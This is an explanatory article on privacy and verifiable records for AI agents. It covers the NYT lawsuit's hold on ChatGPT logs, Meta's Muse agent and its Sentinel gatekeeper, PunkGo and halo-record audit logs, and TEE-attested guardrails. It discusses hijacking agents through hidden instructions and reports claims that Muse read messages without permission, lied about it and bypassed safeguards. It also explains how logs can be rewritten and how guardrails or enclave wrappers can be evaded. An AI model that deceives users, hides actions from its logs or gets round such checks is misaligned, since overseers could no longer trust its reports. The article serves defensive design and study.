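OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, in June. Its lawyers argued in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order forced the company to abandon its commitment to let users control whether it keeps their conversations. Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT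 to infringe copyright. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that he also suggested OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings. Users may therefore have agreed to some retention of this kind, but few are likely to have expected a newspaper's copyright suit to stop OpenAI from erasing chats they had deleted.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (US District Court, Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. The company still had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to roughly 90 web domains that the publishers had identified, many of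 them news sites. In an update on 22 October, OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted late that month were still awaiting erasure when Wang issued her order.

The publishers also wanted to read chats, first asking for 1.4 billion conversations and later for a random sample of 20 million, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI fights New York Times demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Digital Watch's *New York Times lawsuit prompts OpenAI to strengthen privacy protections* reports that OpenAI offered targeted searches and summary usage data instead, but the publishers refused. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample and then refused to reconsider. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she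 found the anonymised logs relevant and protected by several safeguards.

The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, so every chat in it predates the preservation order. OpenAI's ordinary storage had already created the record the publishers wanted. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, said a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. That is a little unfair, since many users like to return to old chats. But a company has to protect every conversation it stores, and removing names does not always hide the person's identity. If one of Mara's chats mentions a hotel, a date and an employer, a colleague could probably recognise her.

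A court can also demand records from Mara's laptop, but the demand would normally go to Mara, who could object and would know what she was handing over. ChatGPT's users depended on OpenAI to argue for them while it was defending itself against a lawsuit.

### What Muse keeps on Meta's computers

Muse became available in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users write to it in an app, on the web or in WhatsApp, and it can answer email, fill in forms and make purchases, even after they close the app. Each user has a virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software that can share physical hardware with other VMs while staying separate from them. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a Meta vice president who worked on the product, calls the VM the "system of record" for everything the user puts into Muse. The VM holds the user's files, as well as the data and credentials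 for every service the user connects.

Sheasha's team designed the VM on the assumption that someone may take control of the agent, for example through instructions hidden in an email. The team therefore isolated the agent, its tools and the user's working files in one part of the machine, and full administrator rights there don't extend to the rest. Passwords are kept outside that part. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, the model works with placeholders, and a separate program replaces them with the real passwords as a request leaves the VM. The payment company Stripe supplies a one-time card number for each purchase, so the agent doesn't see the user's real card number either.

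Every request to the internet must also pass through Sentinel, a second agent that runs on the same VM and that Muse cannot override. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel checks for an existing policy that allows the request and asks the user if it finds none. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) adds that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something.

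Sentinel would probably stop a hijacked agent from sending Mara's bank statement to a stranger, but it is less clear that it would catch a wrong amount. If Mara had allowed Muse to submit claims on her employer's portal, a claim for 842 euros instead of 84.20 would go to the same address and might fit the same policy. She would then have to notice the mistake herself, assuming Muse asked her to confirm the claim.

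### What Meta and the sites can see

Sentinel protects the user from the agent and from outsiders, but not from Meta. Sheasha writes that the VM sends out limited data for inference (running the model) and telemetry (measuring how the product is working). Separate models inspect the traffic to and from the main model for dangerous uses and hidden instructions. Meta's policies forbid it from looking inside a user's VM, but Meta vice president David Singleton told Wired that the company technically could, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta may also train its models on users' interactions with Muse unless they opt out.

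XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, notes that both the browser and the model's inference may run outside the user's VM. Meta's promises about what stays in the VM therefore don't cover what happens to data that the agent has to send elsewhere to work.

Keeping so many people's accounts in one place also makes a security failure more serious. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026), which cites internal posts and an anonymous employee, reports flaws that could have let a user break out of a virtual machine and reach sensitive Meta databases.

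Meta promises not to share conversations or data in the VM with its advertising systems, but some information can still reach them through the sites Muse visits. Search Engine Journal points to a warning in Sheasha's post that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity" to those sites. If Muse buys a shirt from a designer's website, the designer may use that visit to show the user an advertisement on Instagram, which Meta owns. Meta could therefore earn money from what Muse does in the VM without breaking its promise.

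Some services can identify Muse because Meta has built a connector, a direct link to the service's API. For other sites, Muse opens a Chromium browser and uses the page as a person would. A company's expense portal is unlikely to have a connector, so the visit would look to the employer like Mara's own unless the hardware or a data centre's network address revealed the agent.

The division between the user's browser and Meta's may also become less clear. In November 2026 Meta brought Muse to a sidebar in Chrome (Constantin, 2026, *Meta Muse lands in a Chrome sidebar*). If the sidebar only displays the conversation, the work and its record remain with Meta. If it can also act on the user's open page, some of the evidence will again come from the user's machine.

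### The encrypted version

Meta has announced a version called Muse Confidential VM, in which the whole machine runs in a trusted execution environment and only the user has the key. Meta itself could then not read the files or conversations stored there. Mark Zuckerberg said that Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging service Signal, had joined the company to design it. Meta has promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but AI Central reported in September that Meta had given no dates for either.

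The September launch did not include the encrypted version. Meta said it would release that version later in 2026, and it is unclear whether it has.

If the encryption worked as described, a court that demanded the contents of Mara's VM from Meta would get data that Meta could not read. The bank and the employer would still have their own records of her visits. The model also has to read a conversation to answer it, so Meta would need to protect the computers that run the model if they are outside the VM. Meta already does something similar in a different product, Incognito Chat, which runs the model inside hardware that Meta can't inspect (Barczentewicz, *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*). Mara would also need remote attestation to check that Meta had really sealed the machine.

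### Declared collection and actual traffic

Anyone can easily look up what data an assistant's maker says it collects. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, compared the App Store data declarations for 13 AI chatbots. TechRadar's *Meta Muse has already broken a record* reports that Muse's declaration covered 31 of 35 possible types of data, second only to Meta AI's, which covered 33. Google Gemini's covered 24 and ChatGPT's 17, while Pi's listed little more than a user ID, product interactions and crash data.

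These numbers show how much Meta reserves the right to collect, not what Muse actually sends. An app would declare "location" whether it uploaded it once or every minute. An agent that handles email, health data and payments also has to declare more than a simple chatbot, however careful its maker is.

To measure what an assistant sends, a researcher can plant invented details in a web page, give the assistant a task there, and search its outgoing traffic for them. This works when the assistant runs in a browser on the researcher's own laptop, because the researcher can usually read the traffic before the browser encrypts it. It is much harder with Muse, because traffic between the VM and Meta's other computers never touches the user's network. Outsiders have to rely on Meta's description or on an auditor Meta lets in. A second privacy advantage of local execution is therefore that people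 can check more of a company's claims for themselves.

### What a company can investigate when it runs the machine

The main argument for hosting is that someone has to be able to investigate when an agent goes wrong. TechRadar mentions users who allege that Muse read their personal messages without permission and then lied about it. According to AI Central, Reuters found that the agent had bypassed safeguards and exposed personal photos when employees tested it. An engineer with access to the VM could compare what the agent did with what it told the user, find the cause and fix it for everyone. With a local agent, the engineer would depend on the user's log.

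Abuse is a harder case because the user may be the one hiding something. Barczentewicz acknowledges that a sealed system makes it harder for human reviewers to enforce safety rules, although he thinks Meta was right to accept this in Incognito Chat. OpenAI's Zero Data Retention offer of August 2026 still lets the company keep images for manual review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in “Zero Data Retention” for its AI* (2026).

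These are good reasons for a company to have some access, but they don't require constant access to everything. For an ordinary mistake, Mara could let an engineer see the relevant part of her VM after she complains. She could do the same with a Confidential VM if Meta gave her a way to unlock selected records. Relying on her permission wouldn't work if Meta suspected her of fraud, because she could refuse. It also wouldn't work for an attack that no user had noticed. Automatic checks on the model's traffic can cover some of these cases without a person reading it.

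Meta's control of the machine creates another problem when Meta is a party to the dispute. The company promises users "a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". Every request has to pass through Sentinel, so a log kept there could record requests that the agent left out of its own account. That would improve on the agent frameworks examined in *Hearsay*, where only the program that runs the tools writes the record. But Meta builds both Muse and Sentinel and runs them on its own hardware, so if Mara accused Meta of removing an entry, the trail could not prove her right or wrong.

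### The expense claim on Meta's machine

Suppose Mara uses Muse for the whole claim. In step A, the agent opens her bank's website in a browser that Meta runs, so the entire page reaches Meta's computers, including payments unrelated to the hotel. If the tool had run on her laptop, the provider would have received only "Hotel, 84.20 EUR". But with Muse, an extension or malware on her laptop can no longer change what the agent reads, and Mara can't type in a false tool result. If Meta saved the page, Meta could show that the amount was there when Muse read it. The record would also have to show who was using the browser at the time, because people can type into Muse's browser themselves.

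Step B begins with Mara uploading the receipt, because it is on her laptop, where Muse can't read it. Meta then has a full copy of the receipt, with her name, the hotel's address and the dates of her stay. Meta could show by comparing hashes that the portal received exactly the file Mara uploaded, but not that the file was genuine. If the hotel had emailed the receipt, Muse could take it directly from her inbox, which would save the upload and be better evidence of where the receipt came from, but Mara would have to let Muse read her mail.

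Hosting makes the biggest difference in step C. The employer's server still can't show who chose the amount, but Meta might have the model's output, the request that passed Sentinel and any approval Mara gave. If the model wrote 842 after reading 84.20, those records would show it without relying on anything stored on her laptop. To see them, the employer would need her cooperation or a court order to Meta. Unless the judge limited the order to this claim, it could also expose her bank pages and email, which the same VM may hold.

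## A log kept on the user's own machine: PunkGo

Meta writes and stores Muse's audit trail, so Mara would have to trust Meta in any dispute about it. She could instead run an agent on her laptop and keep the log there. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people have a right to a complete, verifiable record of what an AI agent does on their own hardware. Zhang also wrote PunkGo, an open-source program that keeps a tamper-evident log of those actions, which means that anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log can detect later changes to it.

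According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents log to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. With PunkGo, agents instead submit their actions to a separate program, and only that program adds entries to the log. Zhang calls it the kernel, but it is an ordinary program and not the core of the operating system.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

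PunkGo organises the log's hashes in a Merkle tree. The bottom row contains one hash for each entry, each higher hash covers two hashes below it, and a single hash at the top, the root, covers the whole log. PunkGo uses the tree design from *RFC 6962*, the specification for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

Suppose Mara's log has four entries. In e1 the agent reads her bank page, in e2 it opens the receipt, in e3 it submits the claim, and in e4 it reads the portal's reply. H is SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output is 32 bytes long. The kernel builds the tree like this:

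```
L1 = H(0x00, e1)    L2 = H(0x00, e2)
L3 = H(0x00, e3)    L4 = H(0x00, e4)

N12 = H(0x01, L1, L2)
N34 = H(0x01, L3, L4)

root = H(0x01, N12, N34)
```

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish hashes of entries from hashes of other hashes, so nobody can pass one off as the other.

Suppose Mara's employer already has the root and wants to check e3. Mara sends e3 and two hashes, L4 and N12. The employer computes L3 from e3, then N34 from L3 and L4, and then the root from N12 and N34. If the result matches the employer's root, e3 was the third entry in that log. If Mara had changed the amount in e3, L3 would be different, and so would every hash above it. The employer doesn't see the bank page or the receipt, because the proof contains only hashes of the other entries.

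Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 14 levels above the entries has room for 16,384 of them, so a log of 10,000 entries needs at most 14 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that makes 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports. In a plain hash chain, the employer would need every entry from e3 onwards to check e3 against the latest hash, so Mara would have to reveal much more.

A Merkle tree can also show that a log has only grown. If the employer saved the root, N12, when the log contained only e1 and e2, Mara can later send N34. The employer then checks that N12 and N34 together produce the new root, which proves that the first two entries have not changed.

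### From an action to a receipt

Suppose Mara's agent has just run a program that submits her claim. The kernel records this in seven steps.

1. It checks that the agent is active and that its permissions cover this target and this type of action.
2. It calculates the cost of the action in "energy", a budget that keeps one agent from flooding the log.
3. It reserves that amount from the agent's budget.
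4. It checks the format of the submission, which must include hashes identifying the program's input and output, and a number that indicates whether the program succeeded.
5. It deducts the energy.
6. It adds the entry to the log and updates the tree.
7. It returns a receipt with the entry's identifier, position and hash.

Mara can also require approval for certain actions. The kernel then logs a request and waits for her answer while the agent continues with other work. If she refuses, the kernel logs her refusal and still deducts a fifth of the agent's reserved energy, so that an agent can't keep making requests without using energy. But the kernel never runs tools itself, so her refusal stops an action only if the agent's software waits for her answer.

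The permission check in step 1 has a similar weakness. The agent submits the result only after running the program, and the kernel doesn't log submissions it rejects. If the agent filed a claim on a site that Mara had not allowed, the log might therefore contain nothing about it, although she would probably want to know about that action most. Zhang left rejections out deliberately, arguing that the energy each attempt uses discourages agents from testing their limits. But in the sequence above, the kernel rejects a forbidden action before deducting any energy. Zhang also describes logging rejections as an optional extension, which would suit Mara better.

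### Tests and timings

Zhang tested the kernel on a desktop computer with a 20-core Intel processor. In one test, Zhang submitted five actions and then changed the third directly in the database, bypassing the kernel. The altered entry no longer matched its hash in the tree, and its proof failed against the original root. In another test, the log recorded all 15 permitted actions and none of the 5 forbidden ones. In a third, a verifier that used none of the kernel's code accepted proofs for all ten entries. Zhang also gave an agent a budget of 100 units and had it make changes that used 15 units each. The kernel accepted six and refused the seventh.

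These are small tests of whether the program follows its design, and Zhang supports the general guarantees with proof sketches that haven't been machine-checked. The tampering test also depended on the original root surviving. Zhang changed the entry without rebuilding the tree to match, which a more thorough forger would do.

The kernel is fast enough for personal use. It handled about 400 actions a second, while Zhang expects a personal agent to take hundreds or a few thousand a day. The median processing time was 0.67 milliseconds for actions that read something and just under 1.3 milliseconds for actions that create, change or run something.

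The program took longer to produce a proof as the log grew, reaching 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, because it loaded every hash before selecting the 14 it needed. Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would reach 100,000 entries in 100 days, so this version would have needed improvement before Mara could use it for years.

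### What an entry establishes

Zhang writes that the kernel "records what agents claim to have done", which may differ from what happened. In step 4 the kernel checks that a hash has the right format, but not that any file matches it. If malware changed 84.20 to 842 before the agent submitted the tool's output, the kernel would record the wrong amount.

The kernel also can't record an action that nobody submits. Zhang's completeness guarantee covers only actions that reach the kernel with the necessary permission and budget. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes that the service an agent calls should sign the receipt, says PunkGo's owner can observe every action at the kernel level. That overstates what the owner can observe, since the kernel only receives reports of actions.

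PunkGo's adapter for coding agents connects to Claude Code and Cursor through hooks, which run extra code whenever the model uses a tool. This improves the reporting because the model can't skip the log by forgetting to report a call. But if a tool starts another program, the hook may not capture everything that program does. PunkGo has since added support for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. All three products are for writing software, so an agent that files expenses in a browser would probably need its own adapter.

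According to Zhang, PunkGo is designed to withstand agents that can only submit actions to the kernel, but not someone with administrator rights, who can stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the whole tree. That person is usually the owner on a personal laptop, and may be a system administrator on a company's computer.

The separation between agent and log may also be weaker in practice than in Zhang's model. A coding agent can often use the command line and runs under the user's account. If the log's database belongs to the same account, the agent may be able to edit it without administrator rights. To prevent this, Mara would need to run the kernel under a separate account or restrict the agent's access to files.

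### Deleting an entry and rebuilding the chain

Anyone who controls a log can rewrite it with little work. *halo-record*, a small open-source package, is a clear example because its hash chain uses no secret key. Brian Kuan wrote it for companies that sell agents and want to show customers what those agents did, but Mara could also run it on her laptop.

The package converts each record r to a standard text format, together with the previous record's hash, and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result. The first record uses 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. Suppose Mara has four records and deletes the third, in which the agent submitted her claim:

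```
before:
h1 = H(zeros, r1)   h2 = H(h1, r2)   h3 = H(h2, r3)   h4 = H(h3, r4)

after:
h1 = H(zeros, r1)   h2 = H(h1, r2)   h4' = H(h2, r4)
```

If she only deletes the line, the fourth record still refers to h3 and the verifier reports a broken chain. If she also replaces h3 with h2 in the fourth record and recomputes its hash, the verifier reports no error. Deleting the newest record is even easier, because no later hash depends on it.

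The package's documentation acknowledges that an operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain", but it also claims that a chain the operator holds proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. In brian_kuan's *Show HN*, where Kuan presented the tool on the forum Hacker News, a reader asked why the holder couldn't edit and reorder records and then recompute the hashes. The reader was right, because anyone who can rebuild the chain after a deletion can also rebuild it after any other change. Kuan agreed that the protection comes from publishing checkpoints on a schedule, and added that a customer would notice a missed one.

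### What an outside witness adds

The checkpoint goes to a witness, somebody outside the operator's control who regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. Suppose a witness stored the number 4 and the hash h4 before Mara deleted the third record. Her rebuilt chain has only three records. She could add a harmless fourth, but its hash would not be h4. If the chain has grown to nine records by the time somebody checks it, the verifier uses the stored number to find the fourth record and compare its hash with h4.

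The witness never needs to see the records, so Mara gives up little privacy for this protection. But Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to a customer, and reports that Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting a witness. One Hacker News reader thought the main difficulty was that no well-known organisation had offered to host one.

A witness also can't detect every omission. If Mara writes a record and deletes it before the next checkpoint, the witness has no trace of it. More frequent checkpoints leave her less time to do this, but they don't help with an action she never recorded. The documentation calls the comparison with the witness a "completeness verdict", which overstates what it establishes. The proof by Zhao and colleagues that signatures and hash chains cannot establish completeness also covers independent checkpoints, because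 an unrecorded action doesn't change a checkpoint of the recorded entries.

A later release of PunkGo added signatures to its checkpoints. A signature shows which copy of the kernel produced a root, but the signing key is on the same computer as the log. At most once every five minutes, the adapter also sends a checkpoint to a timestamping service, by default a free one run by DigiCert. The service confirms that a root existed by a certain time, so Mara could not rebuild the log a week later and give it last Tuesday's timestamp.

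Mara could still prepare two logs on Tuesday and have the service timestamp both. The adapter stores its timestamps on her laptop, so she could later show whichever log suited her and discard the other. A witness that keeps its own copy of each checkpoint and requires a single growing log would detect the conflict.

PunkGo's advertising overstates the log's protection against tampering. The project's page says the user can't delete or forge the record, but acknowledges further down that someone with administrator rights and the signing key could rebuild the tree.

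### When a server has to check the log

When Mara checks her own log, it doesn't matter much that she could rewrite it, because she gains nothing by deceiving herself. If the log contains a submission for 842 euros, she has a good lead on what went wrong, provided that the agent's software reported the action accurately.

Mara's employer can't rely on the log in the same way. Suppose she submits 842 euros herself, then blames the agent and offers a PunkGo log as evidence. She can write the entry, build a tree that includes it and send a valid proof with the matching root. The proof would check out, but it would show only that the entry belongs to the log she supplied, which is hardly better evidence than a written statement from her. The provider would have the same problem if it had to decide whether a tool result was genuine.

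Mara could also show her employer and the provider different logs, each with a valid proof. Zhang notes that two verifiers can detect this by comparing roots, but a log that one person keeps on one machine has no second verifier unless its owner sends roots elsewhere.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a flight crew's logbook with a flight recorder. Investigators have to trust the crew even if its logbook is honest and careful. A flight recorder is more convincing because its manufacturer builds and seals it, and an independent investigator controls how it is opened. PunkGo is like the logbook when Mara has administrator rights. Zhang lists running the kernel inside a trusted execution environment as future work. This would make PunkGo more like the recorder.

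Meanwhile, the provider could act as the witness. Mara's client already sends it a message after each tool call, and could include the log's current root. The provider would hold 32 extra bytes per call and learn nothing about the other entries. If Mara later claimed that the tool had returned a different amount, the provider could check whether her log still matched the roots from that evening. This would reveal an entry she had changed since then, but not one that was false when she first logged it.

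### Receipts that catch the model's mistakes

Keys on the user's own device are more useful when the goal is to check the model. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu also uses the sealed receipts to check the model's answers. The program that runs the tools prompts the model to label each statement as a tool's output, an inference, a report from an outside source, a finding that something is absent, or an unsupported opinion, and to cite the receipt it relies on.

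Suppose the tool finds one hotel charge of 84.20 euros. Besides the hashes, the receipt contains the number of results and important facts such as the amount. If the model's answer to Mara lists two charges, or gives the amount as 842 euros, the program can spot the mismatch. It can also find a call that has a receipt but is missing from the answer.

Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error. The checks caught 91 per cent of the errors, wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The results by type of error were as follows.

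| Error in the model's answer | Detected |
|---|---|
| Cites a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Says "nothing found" when the tool found something | 91.3% |
| Misstates a fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| Misstates the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presents an inference as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| Cites a web page it never fetched | 78.4% |

The figure for invented calls is puzzlingly low, since looking up a missing receipt should catch nearly all of them. False inferences are harder to catch because the program depends partly on the model labelling its own statements honestly. Basu acknowledges that mistakes inserted by researchers may differ from those models make in ordinary use.

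The receipts don't help if the tool itself returns a wrong amount. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* also acknowledges that the method can't produce receipts for a web agent whose tool calls the program doesn't control. In that case, the program fetches the cited pages again and looks for discrepancies. This works for a news article, but to check Mara's bank page the program would need her login, and the page might have changed by then.

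### Erasing an entry without breaking the tree

A log that only grows conflicts with the right to have personal data erased. Mara may want to remove a hotel stay from her log years later, but if she deletes or overwrites the entry, its hash no longer matches the tree. Zhang proposes destroying encryption keys instead, but PunkGo had not implemented this when the paper appeared.

The kernel would encrypt each entry before adding it to the log, using separate keys for different people or organisations. It would then compute the tree from the encrypted text:

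```
c3 = Encrypt(key, e3)
L3 = H(0x00, c3)
```

To erase e3, Mara destroys its key. The encrypted text c3 stays in place, so L3 and the root don't change and every existing proof still works, but nobody can read the entry any more. A verifier can still see that the log contains an unreadable entry, so Mara can't use erasure to hide that something happened, as she could by rebuilding the chain.

This works only if she destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups, and if nobody has kept the readable text. PunkGo's entries include a hash of their unencrypted contents. A version that supports erasure would have to encrypt or drop that hash, because somebody could otherwise recover a short entry by checking guesses against it. The number of entries and their times might remain visible, depending on what the kernel encrypts.

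Zhang argues that a person logging an agent on their own computer usually faces no legal conflict, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, exempts purely personal or household activities. Mara's expense claim may fall outside that exemption because she files it for work. If her employer kept the log for all its staff, it would need a way to handle erasure requests, and it might also be legally required to keep some of the same entries.

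## Trusted hardware that vouches for code: Proof-of-Guardrail and TRACE

Mara's employer can't rely on a PunkGo log from her laptop because she controls the program that writes it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could take away some of that control, because even the machine's administrator can't change a program while it runs there. Remote attestation would then identify the program to the employer. In March 2026 researchers used this method to prove that an agent had run a particular safety check, and in August a group of companies presented a standard record for agents on such hardware. Both projects run their agents on servers. The method is harder to apply on a laptop, where suitable hardware is scarce and the owner has the best opportunity to attack it.

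### Checking a program on another computer

Suppose the employer publishes a small program, f, which searches a bank page for a word and returns the matching charge. Mara runs f in a TEE on her laptop. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a verifier can check the result of such a program. In the system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), the verifier also sends a fresh challenge. An exchange that combines the two would go as follows.

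1. The employer sends a nonce, n, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The laptop loads f into the TEE, and the hardware computes a hash of f. This hash is the measurement, m.
3. The program takes a public input x (the word "hotel") and a secret input s (the bank page), and produces the output r ("84.20 EUR").
4. The program computes another hash, d, from the nonce, the public input and the output.
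5. The hardware signs a document containing m and d, using a key that the laptop's other software can't read.
6. The laptop sends the output and the signed document to the employer.

```
r = f(x, s)
m = H(f)
d = H(n, x, r)
document = Sign(hardware key, m, d)
```

The employer follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the processor's maker, such as Intel, to confirm that genuine hardware signed the document. The employer then hashes its own copy of f and compares the result with m. It also recomputes d from the nonce, the word "hotel" and the amount it received, and compares the result with the d in the document. If all three checks pass, f produced this amount after the employer sent its nonce. Mara can't reuse last month's document because it contains a different nonce. She keeps most of her privacy, since the employer never receives the bank page.

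The comparison with m helps only if the employer knows what f does, which is easy here because the employer wrote it. On a rented server, the verifier also has to consider the cloud company's firmware, the software that starts the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential machines but not the source code, so a customer can confirm which firmware started but can't audit it. It also reports that Microsoft has published source code for its equivalent, but customers can't confirm that the running program came from that code. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the verifier's list of approved hashes has to be up to date. An old list might still include a version of f with a known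 flaw.

The hardware also computes m when it loads the program, so m doesn't reflect anything that happens to the program later. If a malicious web page exploited a flaw in f and took it over, m would still match. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American research organisation, therefore treats the running program's state as a separate layer of evidence from the platform and the stored program. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system that attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer stay within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what Mara's employer wants to know, but somebody has to write those limits, and a limit of "submit one hotel claim" would allow a claim for either 84.20 or 842 euros.

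### Proving that a guardrail ran

Many developers run their agents with a guardrail, a program that checks inputs, tool calls and answers against safety rules. If Mara uses somebody else's agent online, she can't see whether the developer runs the guardrail he advertises. He could let her inspect the whole system, but he may consider the agent's instructions a trade secret.

Jin and colleagues solve this by separating the public part of the system from the private part. The public part is a wrapper program that contains an open-source guardrail and its settings. The developer starts the wrapper in a TEE, and the hardware measures it before it loads the private agent, which takes the place of the secret input s. The agent's inputs, answers, and any tool calls pass through the wrapper. With each answer, the wrapper returns a signed document containing its measurement and a hash of the question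 and answer. Mara can check this document on her own computer with the wrapper's public code, without learning anything about the agent's instructions.

The developer can still read everything Mara writes. Jin and colleagues designed the system to protect the developer's secrets, and they assume the developer handles the conversation anyway.

The researchers built it for OpenClaw agents that used the model GPT-5.1 and ran in Nitro Enclaves, a TEE service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. To simulate a cheating developer, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials and a random byte of the signed document in 100. In another 100, they altered the answer after the wrapper had produced it. Verification failed every time, as it should. These trials confirm that the software handles hashes and signatures correctly, but the researchers didn't try to break into the enclave.

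The protection made the agent noticeably slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check (Llama Guard 3) | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's answer in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check (Loki) | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's answer in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

These percentages are approximate because the times varied widely between answers. Signing took another tenth of a second, and the user could verify a document in about 5 milliseconds. Few people would mind waiting this much longer for a chatbot, but the cost could matter more to a small developer. The server for the enclave cost 19.2 cents an hour (about $140 a month), while an ordinary server that could run OpenClaw cost about one cent an hour (about $8 a month). The enclave server costs more mainly because the enclave has to hold a whole Linux system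 in memory.

### What the guardrail proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it worked. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54 per cent of the unsafe material, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was safe. Loki found 81 per cent of the false statements. The researchers write that nobody should advertise their system as a proof of safety.

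Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest developer, who can test wording on his own copy until he finds some that gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice. They recommend that users ask for proofs of well-tested guardrails, but expect most people to rely on the wider community's judgement, since few users will evaluate a guardrail themselves.

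The agent could also attack the wrapper from inside the enclave. The hardware doesn't measure the agent, because the wrapper loads it after the measurement. So if a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands in the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of the agent to text instructions that can't run as code.

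The wrapper called models outside the enclave, reaching GPT-5.1 over the internet and Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that run models. The proof therefore covers the code that requested a safety check, but not the computer that performed it. The wrapper's public code specifies which services it calls, and each user has to decide whether to trust them. Everyone also has to trust AWS, which measures the code and holds the signing keys. Jin and colleagues consider this reasonable because the developer already depends on AWS to run the agent.

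Another weakness of the OpenClaw version is that the agent decides when to offer a proof and the signed hash covers only the answer. A developer could therefore display a genuine "No" under a different question. In Jin and colleagues' sample conversation, a user asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a new crypto token. After "No", the answer on the screen continues "You should not put the entire $20,000", but the signed data has "Do not put the whole". Unless the researchers shortened one of the two for printing, a user who hashed the answer on the screen would get a different hash from the signed one. The model writes the answer once for the signature and again for the user, so it can easily change a few words.

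### TRACE, a common record for attested agents

Proof-of-Guardrail covers one kind of program on one company's cloud. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to be a common format for attested records of all kinds of agents. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. OPAQUE contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, on 25 August 2026. In the foundation's announcement (Linux Foundation, 2026), an OPAQUE executive argues that such evidence works as a standard only if the vendor that produces it doesn't control it.

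PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the download page for the format's software library, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. This is a shortened version:

```json
{
  "model": { "provider": "anthropic",
             "model_id": "claude-sonnet-4-6",
             "weights_digest": "sha256:a3f8..." },
  "runtime": { "platform": "amd-sev-snp",
               "measurement": "sha384:c9e4..." },
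  "policy": { "bundle_hash": "sha256:b2c3...",
              "enforcement_mode": "enforce" },
  "data_class": "confidential",
  "tool_transcript": { "hash": "sha256:d4e5...",
                       "call_count": 3 },
  "appraisal": { "status": "affirming" }
}
```

The `runtime` entry contains the type of hardware and the measurement of the code. The `policy` entry identifies the rules that applied to the agent, and the `appraisal` entry contains a verifier's conclusion about the evidence. The full record also has a signing key, details of how the developer built the software, and a link to a public registry, a Merkle tree that can only grow.

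The only information a TRACE record contains about the tool calls is their number and a hash of the transcript. If Mara's employer received only this record, it would learn that the agent had made three calls. If Mara also handed over the transcript, the employer could check that nobody had changed it or left out a call. That check depends on every call passing through the attested software. The TRACE project's reference implementation enforces rules when an agent calls tools over the Model Context Protocol, but an agent with another way to reach the internet could still act without leaving an entry.

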